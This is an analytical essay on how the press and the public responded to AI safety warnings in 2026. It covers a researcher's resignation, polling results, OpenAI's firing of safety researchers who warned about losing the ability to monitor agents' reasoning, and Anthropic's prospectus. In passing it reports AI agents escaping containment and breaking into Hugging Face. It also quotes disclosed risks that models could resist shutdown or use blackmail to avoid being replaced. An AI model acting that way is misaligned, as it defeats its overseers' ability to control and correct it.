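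Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned his departure on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

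Within days, the heads of rival companies were calling for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) names Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among them. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reported that Amodei also wanted independent auditors to examine companies' safety standards. President Trump replied that the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president.

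Nobody seems to have counted the articles, so the size of the surge is uncertain. Coxon's post had over 25 million views by 11 September and over 170 million about a week later, but a view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. A Reuters/Ipsos poll better indicates how many people the news reached. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. Even so, most participants in the focus groups that Engagious held in July and August had never heard of the break-in at Hugging Face, so the calls for a slowdown clearly reached many more people.

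### The angles business outlets chose

The most detailed business article about Coxon is Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile apparently republished from the Wall Street Journal. It describes his school, his medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, his attempt at commodity trading and an evening when teenage contestants pooled their vouchers to buy hundreds of chicken nuggets. It defines alignment in one clause, mainly to explain that Coxon worked on something else.

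The profile is better than the invented personnel story about Ellen Marsh, which reduced her resignation to a clash of personalities. It quotes Coxon's warning near the top and links it to earlier events in the industry. But a reader learns far more about who Coxon is than about whether he is right.

The profile's other main angle is a split between powerful people. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but thought predictions of armageddon were irresponsible. Huang had a commercial reason to object, because his customers include the companies that were talking about slowing down. The leading AI companies might also gain from rules that hold back smaller rivals. The profile reports this suspicion about the leading companies, which is popular among people who want faster development.

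It also uses the word "doomer", without the usual hostility. Coxon told the interviewer that if the word meant someone who expects people to die unless they change course, he was "definitely a doomer".

Stanciuc, writing for the technology business site The Next Web, instead described a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone. Readers learn much more about the problem from this than from a disagreement between two chief executives, because they can see why a company might continue with work its own staff find frightening.

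Reuters treated the subject mainly as politics in a story about its own poll, which The Straits Times ran as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. It mentioned that the House of Representatives was in recess until November and that data centre construction was boosting the economy while angering voters. It also reported Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance of extinction, but left out his admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. The admission was arguably more useful news, because readers can ask a company what its plan is but can't check a personal estimate of extinction.

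Jobs didn't disappear from business coverage either. At about the same time, the business magazine Fast Company reported Bill Gates's warning of "mass unemployment".

### Why this resignation and not the others

Two earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing that "the world is in peril".

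Understanding AI compares the three and suggests that timing helped Coxon. Stories about companies struggling to control their agents had appeared steadily since the start of summer, and Americans were already angry about data centres. Saunders had no comparable incidents to point to in 2024.

Coxon's wording probably also helped. Saunders talked about responsible decisions, and Sharma named AI as one danger among several. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, gave a date, and attributed the belief to the people building it. A headline writer could use that sentence almost unchanged. Hubinger then became a second source for reporters, one who held a more senior job and gave a number. If Anthropic's staff had said nothing, the story might have faded within a couple of days.

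Coxon told his interviewer that he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified what he said. They included researchers at nonprofits that had warned of catastrophe for years. Some of those nonprofits had funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money. His critics see a coordinated campaign. Both accounts can be true, because people can organise to spread a message that its author sincerely believes.

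Timing can't be the whole explanation, because another Anthropic researcher left at almost the same time. Joe Benton, who had been on the British mathematics team with Coxon, quit the company's safety team in late August and later wrote on X that "we may not survive this". He had better credentials on the subject than Coxon, but he was moving to METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and a researcher changing jobs is a weaker story than one abandoning the industry.

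Luck may have mattered too. Posts spread because people share what others are already sharing, so a small early advantage can grow very large. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much of Coxon's reach was luck.

### What critics said about the coverage

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) accuses reporters of gullibly telling the public, with "zero evidence", that software had become aware and was about to kill everyone. He thinks the story suited technology companies because it made their products sound powerful and prepared the way for laws that would protect them from competition. He also thinks it let news outlets chase clicks without challenging anyone's wealth. He adds that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

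Bode gets Coxon's claim wrong. Coxon was worried about systems that improve themselves and that people can't control, and such systems don't need to be aware. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have had no inner life. The four months are also a little misleading, since Coxon had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

Bode has a stronger case about evidence. The summer's incidents show that companies sometimes lose control of their agents, but there are many steps between a break-in and human extinction. A reporter who repeats Hubinger's 10% figure could at least ask him what those steps are.

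Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, raised a different concern in a reply to CNN's Anderson Cooper. He wrote that AI was already causing harm and that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse" (quoted in Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?*, 2026). This is the distraction argument again, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of such distraction in readers.

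Marcus himself welcomed two developments that September. Senator Richard Blumenthal had written to Altman demanding answers about security lapses, particularly the break-in at Hugging Face, and the public-interest law firm Protect Democracy had filed a lawsuit. The letter is slight evidence against the distraction argument, because Blumenthal asked about past events while public discussion centered on extinction. He might, however, have written it even without that discussion.

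Coxon had written that his colleagues believed AI *could* kill everyone, and Hubinger had put the probability at more than 10%. Some critics answered a prediction that neither researcher had made. Marcus told Cooper that AI "is not going to kill all humans by 2030", and a conservative blogger, in A Plebe's Site's *Mishmash* (2026), assured readers that "we're not all going to die in 10 years". People who heard only "AI will kill us all" or only the rebuttal would have missed that the researchers were describing a possibility.

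#### Who counts as an expert

According to the summary above Hugh Linehan's Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), media coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". The complaint is fair, but reporters can't supply answers that researchers don't have. They can explain what sort of claim they are reporting, as Stanciuc did within a day when she told readers that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate.

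In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball writes that the claims got remarkably little scrutiny because journalists assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He calls Coxon a junior researcher. He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that enthusiasts and doomers from the industry both get a respectful hearing, while outside critics go into a "sceptics box".

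Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what people inside the companies believe, and he is a good witness to that because he worked alongside them for three years. Hubinger backed him up, and Amodei did too, less strongly. But this doesn't make Coxon an authority on whether those people are right. A pretraining researcher has some relevant knowledge, though less than an alignment researcher, and even Hubinger can't point to a past case to justify his number. Most of the coverage that Ball describes seems to have treated the two questions as one.

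Ball also finds it odd that old claims caused such a panic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made them in a 2014 book, Stephen Hawking repeated them, and so did Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ball takes this as a reason for less excitement, but people who accept the warnings could instead complain that newspapers had the same information for years and treated it as a minor subject. Maxime Fournes, the head of the campaign group PauseAI, was mostly pleased, and told supporters that this was "the kind of chance we have dreamed of".

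The press can reasonably answer that it hadn't ignored the subject. The Financial Times published Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" in 2023, and Hinton's departure from Google was widely reported that year. Reporters also need something new to report, and although the opinion wasn't new, a frontier lab's head of alignment science publicly agreeing with a departing critic was.

### Two polls that asked the same question before and after

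The Reuters/Ipsos poll is the closest to a before-and-after test. It surveyed 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September, and 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36% in August and was the highest share since the pollster began asking in March. Only 11% thought the effect was positive, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer.

The published margin of error, 3 points in either direction, applies to a single percentage. A change between two polls has a larger margin because either poll could be off. That margin is the square root of the sum of the two polls' squared margins. If the August poll had the same margin as the September one, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so a 3-point rise falls within it.

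The 3-point rise could be due to chance. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two polls of this kind would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Even before rounding, the rise can't have been more than 4 points, which is still too small to rule out chance.

None of this shows that opinion stayed the same. A true rise of 3 points would mean about eight million more American adults with a negative view of AI, which could matter a good deal in an election. To have a good chance of detecting it, the pollster would have needed at least 4,000 people in each poll. Reuters reported the rise in the second paragraph of its story and the margin of error in the last, without indicating that the rise was too small to be sure of.

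The second comparison points slightly the other way. When Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 people from 19 to 23 March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans thought so. That poll interviewed 1,202 people from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

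| Question | Before | After | Change | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August | 39%, 17–20 September | +3 | about 4.2, if the August poll was similar |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, 19–23 March | 53%, 24–27 September | −2 | about 4.8 |

Quinnipiac's results are consistent with a rise of at most about 3 points in the share of people expecting more harm than good. That share had already risen 11 points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, when hardly anyone had heard of Coxon.

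The March poll is a poor baseline because six months of other news separate it from the September one. Both questions are also too general to detect a new fear of losing control among people who still expect AI to be useful in daily life. Most Reuters/Ipsos respondents had heard about the slowdown, but general attitudes barely changed. Similarly, readers in the Focus Online experiments learned facts from the news without changing their views.

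### Liberals and conservatives

Overall figures can hide large shifts within groups. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures are 61% and 44%. Sampling error can't easily explain the 19-point rise among liberals. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 points.

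The comparison can't show whether liberals changed their minds before or after 8 September, because its two readings are three years apart. But Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which asked a different question, found an almost identical rise before Coxon resigned and coverage surged. The share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026.

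In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, because a 10-point rise among Democrats offset a 10-point fall among Republicans.

Party politics seems to explain this pattern better than newspaper coverage does. Trump supports rapid AI development, and Democratic politicians have called for more control, so voters may be following their own party. Coverage could still have contributed, for example by telling people what their party thought.

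YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September with The Economist, itself a business publication. In it, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. These are single readings, so they show a partisan gap but not a rise. The increase in the title would be evidence that the surge in coverage affected opinion only if concern began rising in September, and the other polls suggest it was already growing well before then.

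### What the one-off polls can tell

Several outlets ran headlines about Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* is typical. The 63% combines 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Another 15% thought the risk was very small, 7% saw none and 15% didn't know. An editor could just as accurately have written that 37% of Americans see at least a significant risk. Neither figure shows whether opinion changed, because Politico doesn't seem to have asked the question before.

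In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In spring, 45% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The 28-point difference can't be read as a rise in concern, because a potential threat to survival is a much weaker claim than the end of the human race, and more people would agree with it at any time. Misuse was still the greater fear after weeks of stories about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

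How divided the parties look also depends on the answer options. In Politico's poll, 61% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats saw at least a moderate risk. The gap was far wider when YouGov counted only those who called the risks very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews conducted from 16 to 18 September with 2,051 adults, reports that views didn't closely follow partisanship. Optimists and pessimists in that poll differed instead on whether they expected AI to take jobs.

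Most of the polls also asked about the pace of development.

| Pollster | Interviews | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US | July | 63% AI is advancing too quickly; 24% about right |
| Politico, US | 13–15 September | 48% pause; 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US | 17–20 September | 55% slowing down would be good; 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, US | 24–27 September | 47% slow down; 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |
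| Opinium, UK | September | 37% pause until stronger safeguards exist; 18% stop |

Support for going slower was already high before the surge. YouGov's 63% dates from July. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll in which more than two-thirds of likely voters backed a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Most of those interviews almost certainly took place before anyone had read his resignation, although the article opened with whistleblowers speaking out. Politico's 48% for a pause is lower than the 57% to 69% that YouGov found in April 2023. Support probably didn't fall, since Politico offered the benefits of continuing as an alternative and YouGov had asked about a pause of only six months. Even so, it is hard to argue that the demand for a slowdown began in September.

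But CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Americans who want companies to slow down and also want to stay ahead of China may not have decided which they would give up.

### Everything else that happened

Even a clear jump in the polls wouldn't have shown that journalists caused it. Millions of people saw Coxon's post directly on X. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown were news in their own right, though the executives might not have made them without the attention he attracted. None of the pollsters reported results by what people read, so the polls can't separate the Wall Street Journal's influence from CNN's, let alone from X's.

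Changes in the technology would also have given people reasons to worry about control even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. Wired's report on the resignation mentioned swarms of agents that had escaped containment and an OpenAI model that had solved a centuries-old mathematical problem in hours. TIME ran a cover story on self-improving AI the same month.

Voters who heard about AI from a candidate might have changed their minds without reading the business press. The midterm elections were less than two months away. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence the week before Coxon resigned. On 15 September, the last day of Politico's interviews, Sanders appeared in Washington with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, at the Pro-Human Assembly.

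A Journal article listed several of these causes together, including opposition to data centres, fear of job losses and protests against Flock Safety's surveillance cameras. The blog A Plebe's Site called this a "mishmash", because people who dislike the cameras object to government surveillance, while people who fight data centres object to their demand for water and electricity. Quinnipiac's March poll supports the blog's point about data centres. Among those who opposed having one locally, 72% mentioned electricity costs and 64% mentioned water.

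The Journal was right to include them, though, because they affect how the polls should be read. Someone with a rising electricity bill can truthfully tell a pollster that AI is having a negative effect on society. If enough people do, the figure rises and can be mistaken for fear of losing control of AI. An Associated Press poll published on 16 September found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Before Coxon resigned, Gallup (2026) had also found that trust in businesses' use of AI was slipping.

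In Britain, Opinium asked people how warnings about AI had affected them. Almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third said they had stopped or cut down.

That may overstate what sounds like the strongest effect anyone found that month, because people are unreliable judges of why they do things, and naming the warnings in the question encourages people to credit them. Some may have cut down because they were bored with chatbots. Others may have meant to use AI less but not done it. Chatbot companies could check, since they know how much people in Britain used their chatbots in August and October.

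## How coverage affects the standing of the AI companies

Anthropic presents itself as the AI company that takes safety most seriously, so it is the clearest test of whether coverage of safety changes what people think of a company. Its share of press coverage more than quadrupled in the first half of 2026, but Americans' trust in it barely changed over roughly the same period, and most still had no opinion of it.

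### Who gets the coverage

CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) has the most detailed counts by company. It covers 12,000 articles that 500 leading outlets in 37 markets published in 2025. OpenAI accounted for 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic for 4%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman had a third of the coverage and Dario Amodei 4%. Journalists often cast OpenAI as the "bad guy" and Anthropic as the "good guy", according to Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust*. But CARMA found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not earned it substantially more favorable coverage.

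Six months later, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), CARMA's report on 6,006 articles from January to June, put OpenAI's share of coverage at 21% and Anthropic's at 17%, just ahead of Google's. Amodei's share of the coverage of AI leaders had also risen to 17%. Sanchis attributes this to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI, and writes that the company's "good guy" positioning had "finally paid off".

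The evidence for that verdict mostly shows visibility. A company in a public fight with the Pentagon will get a lot of coverage whether or not journalists take its side. The extra attention also didn't go to the problem Anthropic warns about most, loss of human oversight. That had been the leading AI risk in CARMA's 2025 coverage, but in 2026 it fell behind cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

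CARMA sells media analysis to communications departments, and the report ends with eight recommendations for them, so it has some interest in finding that a company can benefit from how it positions itself. This is more of a problem for the lessons it draws than for its counts. A jump from 4% to 17% is too large to come from adding eight markets. But CARMA doesn't report business outlets separately.

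A second source covers tone during the dispute itself. Anthropic had refused to lift safeguards that stop its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then signed a contract with the Pentagon. Digiday, a trade publication for marketers, reported scores from the research firm Pulsar, which tracked conversation about both companies from 20 February to 4 March. Anthropic's positivity score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's drop accounted for about 70% of the increase in the gap. The scores reflect only people who were talking about the companies, a minority of the public.

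### Whether people can tell the labs apart

Several 2026 polls named individual companies. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters which companies they had heard of. Axios (2026) published its annual ranking of the reputations of 100 well-known companies, compiled with the Harris Poll. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, used Morning Consult's daily surveys of whether people trust a brand to do the right thing. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a consultancy, reported a poll of 1,566 registered voters about the companies and their chief executives.

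| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who had heard of it (Alvarez and colleagues, March) | 47% | 74% |
| Reputation rank out of 100 (Axios, February–March) | 15th | 68th |
| Adults who trust it (Laughlin, March–April) | 17% | 32% |
| Adults who distrust it (Laughlin, March–April) | 9% | 23% |
| Adults with no opinion (Laughlin, March–April) | 73% | 44% |
| Voters' net rating of its chief executive (Veleonis, May) | −33 | −51 |

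The reputation ranking suggests that Anthropic is far ahead, while the trust figures suggest a tie, with trust minus distrust at 8 points for Anthropic and 9 for OpenAI. The results differ mainly because they count different people. In the method that Axios (2026) describes, people rate only companies they say they are familiar with, whereas Morning Consult counts everyone, including the 73% with no opinion of Anthropic. Among people with an opinion of the company in question, about 65% trust Anthropic and 58% trust OpenAI, a modest lead for Anthropic.

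The 53-place gap between the companies also makes the difference look larger than it is, because the scores are close together. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) reports that OpenAI was 68th in 2024 too, with a score of 71.8. Nvidia came first that year with 81.2, so less than ten points separated first place from 68th. Anthropic has no earlier score for comparison because it only entered the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

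The people who know Anthropic may also like it for reasons other than its safety work. The ranking combines several aspects of reputation, including trust and the direction of the business. Many people who are familiar with the company presumably use its chatbot and like it. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (2026) reports a YouGov survey in which Claude had the highest satisfaction score among current and former users. Yet only 6% of Americans use Claude, compared with 44% who use ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Timing may also have helped Anthropic, since the interviews for the ranking ran from 13 February to 3 March, during the Pentagon dispute.

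Veleonis comes closest to asking about safety directly. It asked voters which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, and 59% chose none of them or weren't sure. Google came first with 10%, so Anthropic got at most 10%. Google is not especially known for warning about AI, and its lead probably reflects familiarity. In the same poll, voters who viewed Anthropic negatively outnumbered those who viewed it positively by at least 20 points. That conflicts with Morning Consult's figures, though one poll measured general views of the company and the other measured trust.

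Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) named Anthropic's role in a dispute over safety and asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Even so, 56% weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

The evidence suggests that most Americans don't distinguish between the labs on safety. The minority who know Anthropic rate it somewhat more highly, but the reasons aren't clear from the polls. In Laughlin's data, net trust over the year to April 2026 rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and 6 for Google's Gemini, and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI. If coverage alone built trust, Anthropic should have gained more than Gemini, because it had a much larger share of the coverage.

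#### Views of the industry

People judge AI companies much more harshly when a pollster asks about them as a group. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, The Straits Times reported. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 76% thought businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI, though "businesses" includes any shop or bank that uses it. Only 5% in the same poll thought organisations representing their interests were driving AI development, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In Anthropic's own survey, just 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

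Morning Consult found that, on average, more people trusted individual AI brands than distrusted them, but when people judged whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, distrust led by 14 points. Only 13% agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting harm from their products, and 33% agreed that the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns.

Trust in AI companies differs widely by income, which is only a rough guide to who reads business news. People earning at least $100,000 trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly by a margin of 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrusted them by 22 points. A lab could have a decent reputation among Financial Times readers and a poor one in the country as a whole.

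Chief executives appear in much of the coverage, which may not help their companies. They and other senior executives made up 55% of the leading commentators in CARMA's 2026 sample, against 14% for academics. CARMA's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries found that academics were the most trusted voices on AI and chief executives among the least. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports a CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of people aged 18 to 34 distrusted each of seven executives to expand the use of AI responsibly. Amodei was one of the seven, despite his reputation for caution.

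### Safety as a company attribute

Business reporters write about companies, so they tend to treat safety as something a company has more or less of. Coverage of the Pentagon dispute treated it as part of a company's brand, which Digiday compared with a competitor's. Other stories treat it as a cost, a legal liability or a question of who controls the company. These are all legitimate subjects for investors, but reporters can cover them without explaining whether a particular model is safe.

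#### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Global News, 2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

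The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the outside organisation that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, so talking to METR was his job. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

Global News, a general Canadian outlet, presented the firings as "the latest sign of turmoil inside leading AI companies". That description is fair, but it makes the event a story about a troubled workplace, much like the invented one about Ellen Marsh. The article only briefly mentioned the ability to monitor AI models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed Korbak's full post, in which he said he had spent months warning colleagues that "we're losing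 the ability to monitor what AI agents think".

That warning needs its own explanation, because a reader can learn that OpenAI and its former staff disagree about trust without learning what the warning is about. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and people or software can read it to catch misbehaviour. METR used these records to correct OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack. If future models stop writing down reasoning that people can follow, the next such investigation may be impossible.

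Reporters couldn't determine who was right about the firings because OpenAI gave no details of the alleged violations. They could still have reported on monitoring, because whether models continue to produce readable reasoning is a technical question that doesn't depend on why three people were fired.

It isn't clear whether the firings damaged OpenAI's reputation. The 2026 polls described here that name the company all took place before October.

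#### Anthropic sells its shares

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus in which American companies must describe the risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages for risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press business story. SpaceX had used 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus.

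CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* followed the page count with the question "What could possibly go wrong?" But many of the risks were ordinary, such as losing key staff or depending on chips from Taiwan. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The page count is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are.

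Some of the risks were very unusual. Anthropic wrote that models could "resist shutdown" and use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models might develop too fast for it to evaluate, because they now contribute to its research.

A prospectus has to explain how a danger could hurt shareholders, so it presents safety as a financial matter. Anthropic warned that moving too fast could increase the chance of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The list puts incidents in which people get hurt next to bad publicity because both could reduce the value of the shares. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it may have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" if the model shows dangerous abilities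 after its release. The company also told investors that people could sue it over harm its models caused.

Anthropic added that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. That is consistent with the polls. If people don't tell the labs apart, even a careful company can suffer for a competitor's mistake.

Coverage and public opinion also differ on who is responsible for AI. In CARMA's 2026 sample, journalists most often placed responsibility for AI's future on governments and regulators (35%), followed by AI companies (32%). In the survey, 33% of people said AI companies should be most responsible when AI causes harm, and only 10% said governments. In Anthropic's survey, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm as a way to make AI benefit humanity, more than chose any other option. Legal liability may therefore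 be one of the more useful safety topics that business reporters can explain to many readers.

The business coverage also treated safety as a question of who controls the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical business column, counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and warned that "public shareholders will have zero voice in how the company is run". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the danger was "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

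Fortune's October headline began "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk". The article explained that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. The seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The comparison with Zuckerberg is useful to an investor who wants to know whether anyone can overrule the founders, but a reader interested in safety needs to know whether anyone would stop the release of a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the newsletter writer thezvi judged that the trust looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

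The Los Angeles Times column also made the warning sound more like a confession by telling readers that Anthropic had listed human extinction as a possible result of its own work. The sentence it quoted was about "sufficiently advanced AI systems" in general, and it mentioned extinction only as a possibility if people failed to develop and deploy them responsibly. Anthropic clearly builds such systems, so the columnist's inference is reasonable, but the company had worded the sentence to avoid saying it so directly.

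On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares, and the price rose 17% on the first day. The Associated Press reported that the company had "pulled off the biggest IPO ever". Within a week the shares had fallen below the offer price, and Fortune asked, "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?" Neither headline mentions safety. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, so warnings about AI safety evidently hadn't put investors off, though this doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

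### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies talk about catastrophe because it is good for business. Warning that a product might end civilisation suggests that it is extraordinarily powerful, which is what a company would like customers and investors to believe. The warnings also bring free publicity, and they may encourage rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't.

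In Verasight's June survey, 43% of Americans thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, for example by blocking competition. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 15% thought both motives mattered equally and a third weren't sure.

Critics usually cite Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of the harm it might do. The decision advertised Anthropic's technology without letting most people check the claims. It also gave up, or at least delayed, income from a model that customers presumably wanted. Sincere worry or a desire for publicity could have led to the same announcement, so the decision alone doesn't show which motivated Anthropic.

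Philip Ball makes a subtler version of the argument in Prospect. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so clever, and writes that the companies now seem to believe it themselves. If so, the warnings are sincere but still flatter the companies, and proving that executives mean what they say wouldn't answer his criticism.

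#### Reasons to doubt it

Staff have raised similar concerns where they had little to gain commercially. Korbak said he had warned colleagues inside OpenAI for months before he was fired. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to make his warning, and Evan Hubinger then admitted that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which was unlikely to help its marketing. This is good evidence that many employees are sincere, but weaker evidence about executives, who might hire worried researchers and still see a commercial use for their worries.

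Warnings about AI can also hurt the companies that make them. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that draws on Politico, reports that Anthropic told investors its public statements on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, lost government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions. The Pentagon had already called the company a supply-chain risk, but it did so after Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses, so that case shows how acting on a principle can hurt a company, rather than how predicting a catastrophe can. Politicians who take the predictions seriously may go much further, as Senator Sanders did with his bill to ban superintelligence.

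The prospectus also fits poorly with the marketing theory. If talk of extinction raises a company's valuation, Anthropic should have emphasized it when asking investors for $81 billion. In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus a month later mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as prosaic. He thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

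Some of that restraint may have come from lawyers, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. The founders also used their mission to appeal to investors, writing that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". So the company may have wanted investors to admire its caution without thinking too much about those dangers.

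Finally, if the warnings are a campaign to win public trust, they aren't working very well. In an August 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei acknowledged a "crisis of trust" but rejected the idea that a "glitzy marketing campaign" could fix it. He argued that AI companies would win trust by actually curing cancer, and that critics should complain about the companies' failure to deliver such benefits rather than about their messaging. His denial is weak evidence that the warnings aren't marketing, because a chief executive would probably deny running a marketing campaign whether or not he was running one. The low trust is somewhat stronger evidence, although a campaign aimed at investors or large customers could succeed while the public remained hostile.

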